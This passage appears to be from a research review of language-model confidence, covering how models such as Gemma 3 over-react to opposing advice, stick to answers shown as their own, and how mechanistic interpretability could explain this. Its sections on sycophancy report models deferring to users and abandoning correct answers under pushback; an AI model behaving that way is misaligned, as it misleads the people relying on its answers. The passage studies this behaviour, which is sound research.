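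The results from the small DeepSeek model can't be used to test overweighting, because the model could not use the advice. It switched more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no difference. The claim about confidence is therefore based on three models, two of them from the same family.

### The point at which a model gives up its answer

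In a different analysis that avoids the problems with ratios, Kumaran and colleagues plotted Gemma 3 12B's switch rate against its initial confidence, using trials where its initial answer was hidden and the advice opposed that answer. They used 10,000 questions per condition. They limited adviser accuracy to between 50% and 70% because the model almost always switched when advisers were more accurate. The model nearly always switched at low confidence but abruptly stopped switching above a certain level. An S-shaped curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

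This threshold is in the wrong place, but its sharpness is not a fault, since an ideal observer would also switch answers on one side of a threshold and keep its answer on the other.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

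In effect, the model treated a 60% adviser as if it were right 92% of the time. The top row shows the over-reaction most clearly, because an adviser at 50% offers no information on a two-option question, and the prompt included a reminder that 50% was random chance. A calibrated confidence of 0.77 corresponds to a lead of about 4 in the raw logits. With that lead, the model would give the same letter about 98% of the time if the first prompt were repeated, but a contradiction from the 50% adviser made it switch half the time.

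The threshold was 0.77 for one adviser but much higher for the other two. If the model had ignored the stated accuracy and treated another model with the same training as about as accurate as itself (76%), all three thresholds would have been about 0.77.

### How well the benchmark holds up

The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. But the prompt describes the adviser as a model trained on "exactly the same dataset", so the two models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

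Suppose that in the worked example the model and adviser are both right 5 percentage points more often than independence implies, and both wrong 5 points more often, a correlation of about 0.27. The probability that only the model is right is then 0.19, and the probability that only the adviser is right is 0.09, so opposing advice should lower the model's confidence only to 0.68. Agreement is weaker evidence than under independence because the adviser may share the model's error, so it should raise confidence only to 0.85. If the model still ended at 0.37 after opposition and 0.91 after support, the ratios of actual to warranted change would be about 3.6 and 2.4. The over-reaction to opposition would be worse than reported, and the response to support would no longer look rational.

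This correction depends on whether the model or the adviser is more reliable. When the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence, shared errors make disagreement a stronger sign that the model is wrong, which justifies a larger fall in confidence. Shared errors don't change the thresholds in the table, because an ideal observer is indifferent when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and a correlation lowers both probabilities by the same amount.

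The scaling temperature is a second weak point, because Kumaran and colleagues fitted its value of 3.3 to first answers and then used it for second answers too. If advice made the model's logits more extreme in general, 3.3 would be too low for the second turn and would exaggerate every change.

Doubling the temperature for the second turn would halve the logit gap. In the worked example, final confidence after opposing advice would be about 0.43 instead of 0.37, and the ratio would be about 2.2 instead of 2.58. The answer would still flip, because no positive temperature can change which logit is larger. Even a very high temperature could only raise confidence to 0.5, which is still a fall 1.8 times as large as the warranted one. Confidence after supporting advice would be 0.76, below its starting point of 0.80, so the model would seem to lose confidence when someone agreed with it. A doubled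 temperature is also hard to reconcile with the neutral condition, where the original value gave nearly identical average confidence on both turns.

The adviser's stated accuracy was made up. Every question appeared with advice opposing the model's first answer, so that advice was right only when the first answer was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. The model could not have known this, so it is fair to judge it by the accuracy stated in the prompt. But the experiment cannot show whether the model's final confidence would have been accurate with a real adviser.

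The exact ratios depend on unverified assumptions. The finding that Gemma 3 12B abandons answers it should keep is better supported, especially for the adviser at 50%.

### Whether the over-reaction is sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or deferring to a user more than the evidence supports. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it may share a cause with the over-reaction to disagreement, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, may teach it to defer to others. But they argue that simple sycophancy would make a model overweight agreement and dissent equally, whereas Gemma 3 12B overweighted dissent far more. They add that the model resisted advice when it was confident and became more stubborn when it saw its own answer.

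Sycophancy does not obviously predict equal overweighting of agreement and disagreement. A deferential model moves towards the user's position, so it has little room to move if the user already agrees with it. Even an equal pull in both directions would look unequal on a probability scale. In the worked example, confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.37, which is 2.58 times the warranted fall and a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The same shift upwards takes confidence from 0.80 to 0.965, which is only 1.6 times the warranted rise. A symmetric pull could therefore produce about two thirds of the gap between the reported ratios.

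Some asymmetry probably remains, since the reported ratio for supporting advice was 1.095, not 1.6. The behavioural model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to trivia questions also suggests an asymmetry. With the answer hidden, it gave opposing advice a weight of 3.1 and supporting advice 1.7 on the log-odds scale. These weights are only roughly comparable, because the printed formula rescales the adviser's accuracy differently for opposing and supporting advice.

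Their other two arguments are weaker evidence that the over-reaction is distinct from sycophancy. A sycophantic pull of constant strength would also change uncertain answers more often than confident ones. Stubbornness in the visible condition shows that sycophancy isn't the only influence on the model's answers, but the over-reaction could still be sycophancy.

A stronger reason is that the advice comes from another model, and the user passes it on without endorsing it. When the model's answer is hidden, the prompt contains the question, "xx" and a recommendation for one option, so the model could detect a conflict only by working out which option it would choose itself. The 85.0% rate and the ratio of 2.58 therefore measure excessive reliance on a recommendation, not a response to open criticism. When the contradiction was visible, the corrected ratio was lower, at 2.0.

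Models can over-react to new information even when no one is criticizing them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as experimental results came in, using a test that requires no stated accuracy. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, so its earlier beliefs should not predict its updates. If strong beliefs tend to weaken, the agent is over-reacting to data, and if they tend to grow stronger, it is entrenched. The tests ruled out entrenchment, and the models seemed to overwrite most of their initial belief at the first step. Some apparent sensitivity to criticism could be a broader tendency to give the latest information too much weight.

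### Answer changes under rebuttal

Studies of open disagreement mostly count changed answers and do not measure confidence. Models may change their answers even when the challenge contains no evidence. Pawitan and Holmes asked 2024 models to "think again carefully" about questions on causal judgement. GPT-4o kept its answer 83% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 39% and Mistral Large 2 13%. When the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double-check, Mistral kept 98% of its answers. A bare request to reconsider probably implies that the answer was wrong. The explanation removes that implication, though asking for a score first may also have contributed to the higher rate.

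In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of an argument without social pressure. They had each of seven models write a case for a wrong option. The same model answered the question in a fresh session, and if it was right, they showed it the argument with a short introduction that did not attribute it to anyone. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. Varying the argument's length from one to ten sentences made little difference on average.

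All seven models switched answers more often when told that they had written the opposing argument themselves in an earlier session. The increase averaged 7.1 percentage points and was 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. In the two-turn experiment, models were more likely to keep an answer presented as their own. Models may therefore give extra weight to anything the prompt presents as theirs, which is different from defending their current position.

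Every argument in that study supported a wrong option, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) counted changes to correct answers as well as to wrong ones. After pushback, a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers, respectively, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy for any model that starts out right more than about a quarter of the time.

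Models released in 2026 vary widely in how they react to disagreement. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about 240 short moral scenarios with eleven commercial models, with and without a single line of pushback, and compared how often the answer changed. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often with the pushback than without it. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the difference was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the mild dispute. Claude Opus 5 did not move under either kind of pushback. Across ten of the models, the two kinds produced almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01.

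A single score for sensitivity to criticism would therefore hide much of the difference between models. In line with the two-turn experiment, the effects were nearly 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's repeated answers were split than on those where they all agreed. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 was certain enough to give the same verdict 21 times out of 21, a stated opinion raised the rate at which it changed that verdict by 17.5 points.

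Moral scenarios have no agreed answer, so we cannot call these changes errors. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have correct answers to check against. Under pressure, one model changed its answer after reworking the problem and finding its mistake. Another over-reacted, giving up correct answers without showing any new calculation.

None of these experiments shows that preference training causes the over-reaction. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models without such training, but they tested only chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, but did not challenge their answers. Huang and Zhang describe a companion study that tracks yielding across 741 training checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, but it inserts a verdict instead of using the model's own. A similar study could show when in training the over-reaction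 appears if it also compared the model's confidence with an ideal observer's.

### Debates in which confidence rose

Models can become more confident when they meet opposition. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three speeches, each debater privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by rating their own chance of winning at 75% or higher.

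Only one side can win, so the two debaters' confidence that they will win should average 50% at every stage. This holds even though the AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, because one debater's advantage is the other's disadvantage. Yet when models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

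The debates differ from the two-turn experiment in several ways that could explain the reversal. Each model had to argue for an assigned side, and it rated its chance of winning rather than the truth of its position. It could see all its own speeches. It also gave each rating just after writing its speech for the round and before seeing the opponent's, so it had always read one more speech for its own side than against it. An instruction to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise to about 3 points, which suggests that the models had given little thought to the other side's case.

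The measures of confidence also differ, since the debaters stated theirs in numbers and the two-turn experiment used log-probability. Kumaran concluded from a direct comparison that log-probability follows the evidence for an answer, while verbal confidence reflects readiness to commit to it. A debater told to win might well report more commitment each round, regardless of how its assessment of the arguments changed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a related difference in strategic games. In early rounds, beliefs measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, and updating got worse as the interaction went on.

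The debates limit how far the over-reaction to advice generalises, but they do not refute it. They also expose a weakness in explaining behaviour by two opposing biases. This kind of explanation can fit either a rise or a fall in confidence after criticism, unless it specifies beforehand which bias will be stronger. The behavioural model by Kumaran and colleagues does specify this for multiple-choice questions, because its weights are fixed. However, it has no term for the content of an argument, or for how much the language model has already written in defence of its side.

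## What outputs can reveal about internal processes, and what a mechanism requires

Kumaran and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 preprint that their findings "furnish a mechanistic account" of confidence in language models. Their experiments varied the prompt and recorded the model's answer and the logits behind it. Users don't normally see logits, but they are the network's final output. The researchers did not examine or alter anything between the prompt and the logits, so whether their account is mechanistic depends on what "mechanistic" means.

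### Three senses of "mechanism"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges people who study the insides of neural networks to adopt these levels.

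"Mechanism" can refer to a description at any of three levels. For stubbornness, a functional description might be that confidence rises by 0.21 when the model can see its earlier answer. An algorithmic description might be that the model adds a fixed amount to the logit of any answer letter it finds in its own earlier turn. An implementation-level description would identify the layers and attention connections that carry the letter forward and add that amount. The functional description is a measured result, while the other two are guesses that would explain it.

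Access to the network's parts is not enough to explain what it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a trivial explanation at the implementation level, which is the complete record of its calculation on a given input. The record shows how the input leads to the output, but for a large model it would contain billions of multiplications per token, and nobody could tell from it why one visible letter matters so much. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes a similar point about Marr's levels. Unless researchers interpret a network's internals, they can say only that its vectors are the representations and its whole calculation is the algorithm.

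Philosophers of science define a mechanism in a way close to the implementation sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. The phenomenon has to be specified first, because it determines which parts belong to the mechanism.

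Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish etiological explanations, which cite the causes of an event, from constitutive explanations, which show how a system's parts produce its behaviour. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain the pop etiologically because it shows how the outcome would have differed if she had heated the balloon less. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates mathematically that they do. A constitutive explanation of the expansion has to describe the gas's molecules.

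The two-turn experiment gives an etiological explanation of stubbornness, which is that showing the model its answer causes it to keep that answer more often. The experiment does not give a constitutive explanation, which would show how the network turns a visible letter into higher confidence. Siegel and Craver use the term "phenomenal model" for a description of a system's inputs and outputs that omits its internal causal structure. An explanation that goes further must describe at least some of the underlying mechanism.

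They also warn against explanations that only rename the phenomenon, such as the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". The "drive for self-consistency" that Kumaran and colleagues propose may do the same if the only evidence for it is that the model stays consistent. Their other proposal, that the visible answer acts as a proxy for the evidence that produced it, has more content because it gives that answer a particular role in the calculation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) calls an incomplete model of this kind, with some parts or activities still missing, a "mechanistic sketch".

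### What the behavioural account can establish

In their behavioural experiments, Kumaran and colleagues changed the prompt while holding the question and the first answer fixed, so they have causal evidence of how inputs affect the model's answers. Their follow-up experiments ruled out some candidate processes, such as pure copying of the visible answer letter.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not treat behavioural and mechanistic work as rivals. Behavioural studies establish what needs explaining, and careful tests of edge cases and breakdowns can reveal behaviour characteristic of a particular algorithm. Even internal experiments depend on behaviour, since researchers who remove a component usually learn what it did from how the output changes.

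The most ambitious part of the behavioural account is a regression that predicts how confident the model will be after it receives advice. Kumaran and colleagues fitted it to Gemma 3 12B's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that they converted to a four-option format. The model answered 40.5% of these correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The basic form of the regression is:

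$$L = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{prior} + \beta_2\,\text{advice} + \beta_3\,\text{shown} \qquad\qquad \text{expected confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The prior is the model's initial confidence in its first choice. The advice term is positive for supporting advice, negative for opposing advice and zero for neutral advice. Its size grows from 0 to 1 as the adviser's stated accuracy rises from 25% to 100%. The last term is 1 if the model can see its first answer and 0 otherwise. A beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, describes how individual responses scatter around the expected confidence. A parallel logistic regression predicts whether the model changes its answer.

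Kumaran and colleagues compared four versions. The score measures how well each version predicts responses it was not fitted to, and higher is better.

| Version | Predictors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prior | 4,969 |
| B | Prior and advice | 8,905 |
| C | Prior, advice and visibility of the first answer | 14,614 |
| D | As C, with separate weights for each kind of advice, and for visible and hidden answers | 17,263 |

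The main text gives a slightly lower score for version D, 17,036. With either score, version D beats version C by more than 2,400 points, with standard errors of about 200. Including visibility produced the largest single improvement.

The fitted weights show what version D predicts. Take a prior of 0.60. If the advice is neutral, expected confidence is 0.59 with the answer hidden and 0.85 with it visible. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, it is 0.18 with the answer hidden and 0.52 with it visible. (The preprint's printed formula for opposing advice does not produce the 0-to-1 range that its text describes. These figures follow the text.)

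Kumaran and colleagues then applied the trained regression to GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K school maths problems, and it still fitted closely, so the biases are unlikely to come from something peculiar to trivia questions. A developer could also use the regression to predict when Gemma will give up an answer on material not used to fit it.

The change from facts to reasoning makes the transfer look broader than it is, because the model, the prompt structure and the fictional adviser all stayed the same. Any internal process that responds consistently to these would transfer too. Kumaran and colleagues also report the maths score only for version D, so it is unclear how much each predictor contributed to the fit.

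The regression is not a plausible algorithm either, at least as printed. With neutral advice and a hidden answer, it cannot predict a confidence above 0.69, even when the model's initial confidence was 1.0. Yet the same Gemma model's average confidence barely changed in that condition on the latitude questions. A regression can fit thousands of trials well and still be wrong about how the model updates its confidence.

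### Three processes that produce the same shift

Even a perfect regression would be consistent with several internal processes. In the invented Ban Pa Sak example, the chosen option's logit lead was 3, and seeing the answer raised it to about 8. Suppose the original lead came from a support of 5 for the chosen option and 2 for the other. At least three processes could raise the lead to 8.

In a fixed-bonus process, the model adds 5 to the lead of any answer that appears in its own turn, so a lead of 3 becomes 8. In a gated copy, one part of the network copies the visible letter and gives it a lead of 13, regardless of the question. A gate then weights this copy and the original evidence equally, and the average of 13 and 3 is 8. In a re-evaluation, seeing the answer makes the model double its support for that option from 5 to 10. Support for the other option stays at 2, so the lead is again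 8.

On this question the three processes give the same letter with the same confidence. They differ on a second question, where the supports are 2 and 1 and the leads become 6, 7 and 3, so more behavioural data can rule out these particular versions. But the gate could open wider when the original lead is larger, and the re-evaluation could amplify weak support more than strong support. With the right adjustments, both would add exactly 5 on every question, and no set of answers could distinguish them from the fixed bonus. The regression's visibility term would fit all three equally well, even though it looks like a fixed bonus.

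Interventions inside the network could distinguish the fixed bonus, the gated copy and the re-evaluation. The experimenter runs the prompt with the answer visible, but patches in the support signals from the run where the answer was hidden. The fixed bonus and the gated copy leave those signals unchanged, so the patch has no effect and the lead stays at 8. The re-evaluation changes the signals, so the patch reduces the lead to 3. The experimenter then holds the gate in place and adds 2 to the chosen option's support.

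| Process | Lead with answer visible | After patching in the hidden-run support | After also adding 2 to the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Gated copy | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Re-evaluation | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The fixed bonus passes on the whole addition, while the gated copy passes on only half, because the copied letter takes the rest of the weight. The test can distinguish even the adjusted versions that no behavioural experiment could tell apart, but the experimenter must know where the support signals and the gate are in the network.

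A developer could subtract a fixed bonus without affecting how the model weighs evidence. If the model instead re-evaluates the evidence, the same subtraction would hide the distortion without correcting it, and the distorted evidence could still affect anything else the model computes from it, such as a written justification.

### How internal evidence can mislead

Experiments inside a network can also support the wrong explanation. For instance, a probe could almost certainly learn to tell whether the first answer was visible or hidden, because one prompt contains a letter where the other contains "xx", but it would succeed just as well in a model with no choice-supportive bias. Williams and colleagues reserve the term "representation" for an internal state whose function is to carry information and so guide behaviour. A successful probe gives evidence that a state carries information,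 but not that the state guides behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats what information a model represents as a separate question from how the model turns that information into behaviour.

Steering may have its effect by changing something other than what the experimenter intended. High-confidence answers tend to come from easier questions and more familiar topics, so a direction that separates them from low-confidence answers may mix confidence with ease and familiarity. Adding that direction could make the model more assertive about everything, or just more inclined to write high numbers. A comparison with random directions of the same length can rule out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but it cannot separate properties that are mixed in one direction.

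The size of the intervention matters too. Suppose an experimenter moves the residual stream 20 units along a direction and confidence rises by 0.20. If showing the model its own answer moves the stream only half a unit along that direction, and confidence changes in proportion to the movement, the direction accounts for a rise of 0.005.

Patching uses values from real runs, which avoids some of these problems. Still, the result depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the original activation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for finding circuits, the researchers note that replacing an activation with zero, with an average or with a value from another input can lead to different conclusions about the same model and task. (A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.)

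Patching can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself. For example, suppose the residual stream contains two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is visible and −1 when it is hidden, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in both cases, although later layers would raise confidence if it were 1. The experimenter patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers increase equally. Copying the visible run's position on that diagonal into the hidden run turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Confidence rises because the patch changed the second number, which never changes in normal use, so the direction seems to carry the bias when it does not. Copying both numbers in full would have produced (1, 0) and left confidence unchanged.

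Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a debate about this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate such dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still be useful if it helps people predict and control the model. That reply would satisfy a developer who only wants to reduce stubbornness, but it does not help anyone who wants to know where the stubbornness comes from.

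### When several circuits fit

Even if an experimenter avoids all these errors and finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, other circuits may reproduce it too. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right output every time. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted in terms of logic gates in about 536 ways.

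They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps. For both algorithms, they found places that matched perfectly under intervention, 159 in total. Causal tests of a network's internals can therefore have the same ambiguity as tests of its behaviour.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. But exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, so it does little to constrain an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model uses the same parts for far more functions, which may narrow the possibilities, but nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a large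 model to check.

Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence by copying, and only the frequency of the words varied. Circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but each circuit also worked on the other words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. When the researchers ran the same procedure on models trained to follow two rules known to rely on different components, it detected the difference.

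Two studies of confidence that list different components do not necessarily conflict. A better test of whether they conflict is whether each circuit works in the other study's setting. The scoring method also affects how accurate a circuit appears. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the ones in the circuit, could raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

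Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same process at the level of organs, cells and molecules without treating the descriptions as rivals. Explanations at different levels can all be correct, but the fixed bonus, the gated copy and the re-evaluation are explanations at the same level, and they predict different results under intervention. At most one of them can therefore be right about a given model on a given question.

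### A standard for a mechanistic explanation

A claim to have found the mechanism behind stubbornness or over-reaction should meet seven requirements: location, content, necessity, sufficiency, specificity, a quantitative link to the behaviour, and generalisation. Meeting all seven does not guarantee that the explanation is unique, but each requirement rules out an error that the others may not.

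Location means naming the layers, token positions or components involved. Without a location, the explanation isn't tied to any part of the network, so nobody can test it by changing that part. A process could be spread over many layers, so the location can include more than one place.

An explanation also has to identify what the located activity represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the residual stream, from its content, or what the direction stands for. The same vehicle may be compatible with several contents. Kumaran found that verbal confidence follows readiness to commit more closely than correctness, so a direction that predicts stated confidence could represent either readiness to commit or correctness. To tell which, the experimenter needs cases where the two differ, such as questions where the model commits firmly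 to wrong answers.

To test whether some activity is necessary for a bias, the experimenter takes a run with the bias and replaces that activity with its value from a run without it. For stubbornness, this means taking values from a run where the model's answer is hidden and putting them into a run where it is visible. If the activity is necessary, the extra confidence should disappear. If the confidence remains, the result is hard to interpret because the network may have a backup route. The experimenter may have to block several routes together to see an effect.

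The test of sufficiency reverses the direction: moving only the relevant activity from the visible run into the hidden run should make the extra confidence appear. This test is needed because a part of the model can be necessary for stubbornness without being specific to it. Removing the model's ability to read the question would probably abolish stubbornness, but that does not make reading the question its mechanism. Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests that combine necessity with sufficiency.

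Neither test would detect the dormant pathway unless the experimenter also checks that the activity changes in normal use. Under Craver's condition for mechanisms, as *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains it, changing a working part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing that behaviour should change the part. Critics object that nobody can intervene on a whole independently of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by refining the experimental criterion and proposing that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. For stubbornness, showing the answer must change the activity, and that change must raise the confidence. The dormant pathway doesn't meet this requirement because its second number never responds to the answer.

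Specificity requires the intervention to change the bias and leave other abilities mostly intact. An intervention on choice-supportive bias should shrink the gap between visible and hidden answers but have little effect on confidence when the answer is hidden. An intervention on over-reaction should bring the model's response to opposing advice closer to the ideal observer's. Making the model ignore all advice would stop the over-reaction, but the model would also lose its ability to use good advice.

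The explanation also has to account for the size of the effect. If removing a component reduced the rise in Gemma 3 12B's confidence after seeing its answer from 0.21 to 0.19, that component would account for only about a tenth of the effect, even if the result were statistically certain. Researchers should change components by amounts that occur in normal runs, and measure the effect on confidence in log-odds as well as probability, because confidence that is already near 1 has little room to rise.

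Finally, the explanation should generalise to new questions, other wordings and, if it makes a claim about language models in general, other models. The behaviour may generalise even when the mechanism does not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may process different examples of one task in different ways, and reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can perform poorly on another. Gemma might therefore be stubborn about trivia and maths for different internal reasons, even though one regression fits both. Checking this would require repeating the interventions on the maths problems. Outside researchers cannot do this for GPT-4o or o1-preview, because OpenAI does not release their weights.

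## Where stated confidence is computed

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups found signs of correctness in language models' hidden activations. Burns and colleagues found directions that separated true statements from false ones without using labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that told true from false with 60% to 80% accuracy across topics. Li and colleagues made a model answer more truthfully by shifting its activations. But this work did not show whether a model uses this information when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues addressed that question in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

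### First-order and second-order confidence

The study borrows the distinction between first-order and second-order models of confidence from research on people, where Fleming and Daw (2017) compared the two in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In a first-order model, the signal that drives a decision also determines the confidence in it. For example, if someone is judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, and their evidence favours left with a probability of 0.7, they answer "left" with 70% confidence. Under this model, their confidence can never fall below 50%, because they would then have chosen the other direction. Yet people often realise, just after pressing a key, that they pressed the wrong one, so their confidence in a choice can fall below 50%.

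In a second-order model, confidence is an inference about how well a related but separate decision system has performed. Fleming and Daw call this computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance. In this model, the person's own response counts as evidence, and confidence can fall below 50%. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) concluded in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that confidence and error monitoring both depend on processing after the decision. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people's confidence tracked their accuracy better when they could use information about their own response.

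A language model's stated confidence would be first-order if it were read from the token probabilities that produced the answer, and second-order if it came from a partly separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked when the model makes this assessment. It might do so when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer, which they call just-in-time computation. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it later, which they call cached retrieval. Knowing when the assessment happens would not establish what it consists of, since a model could store a simple readout of token probabilities or make a fresh evaluation on request.

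If a model computes its confidence only on request, asking about its earlier states may not reveal them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers interrupted a guessing game to ask a model which secret it had chosen. The question adds text for the model to process, so the reply may show only what the model favours at that moment rather than a choice it had already made.

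### What each position in the prompt can depend on

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. The model first answered each question, then received a new prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer. It had to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out its reasoning. Each class began with a different token, so the first token identified the rating. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

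| Position | Text it can depend on | Role in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | The question | Produces the first answer token |
| Post-answer position (line break) | The question and answer | Possible store of confidence |
| Next token | The same, plus that token | Control |
| Colon in the format instructions | Most of the request | Control |
| Final colon (rating position) | The whole prompt | Produces the rating |

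The causal mask prevents activations at the line break after the answer from depending on the later request for a confidence rating. If a state there already resembles the rating and can change it, that is evidence against the view that the model evaluates its answer only when asked.

The mask does not hide every hint of an evaluation, though. Before the answer appears, the prompt introduces a question with "an answer you previously provided before", which may lead the model to assess what follows. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a transformer computes the same vectors whether it reads a text or generates it, but this is true only if the preceding text is also the same. Gemma had originally written its answers under a prompt that began with the confidence instructions. The experiments therefore describe a model rereading an answer, and the conclusion that confidence arises automatically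 while a model generates an answer goes slightly beyond that evidence. Repeating the measurements just after an ordinary answer, with no mention of confidence or of earlier answers, would test that conclusion directly.

The opening line also attributes the answer to the model in every trial. The study therefore cannot show whether the state at the line break differs when the answer is attributed to someone else, which is the most important comparison for stubbornness.

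### Steering, patching and ablation

Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test which positions carry a signal that can change the rating. They computed a confidence direction by taking the average activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added or subtracted this direction, scaled to 6% or 15% of the size of the residual stream, on 200 other questions.

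Steering at the post-answer position markedly raised or lowered the ratings, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the rating position also worked, but its effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the next token or at the colon in the format instructions. This order of layers is consistent with the model evaluating the answer at the post-answer line break and passing the result to the position that produces the rating.

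The stronger setting pushed activations beyond their usual range. At the post-answer position, the steered vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals (1 means they point in the same direction), while about 95% of pairs of vectors from different questions had a similarity of at least 0.998. This displacement alone cannot explain the result, because the next token's vectors moved about as far without affecting the rating, and weaker steering also worked.

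Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, so the evaluation of the answer may start before the line break. Kumaran and colleagues left this position out of their later experiments because it carries part of the answer itself, which makes any evaluation there hard to isolate.

The researchers used patching to test whether the state at the line break is enough to produce the rating. In 200 trials with high ratings, they replaced the answer tokens' embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with an average, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at one position and one layer.

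At layer 25, restoring the post-answer vector recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none (−1.4%). If Gemma's rating of an answer had fallen from "Highly likely" (0.85) to "No chance" (0.05), a 24.3% recovery would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the vector at the rating position recovered nearly everything in late layers, as expected, because the model converts that vector directly into the rating.

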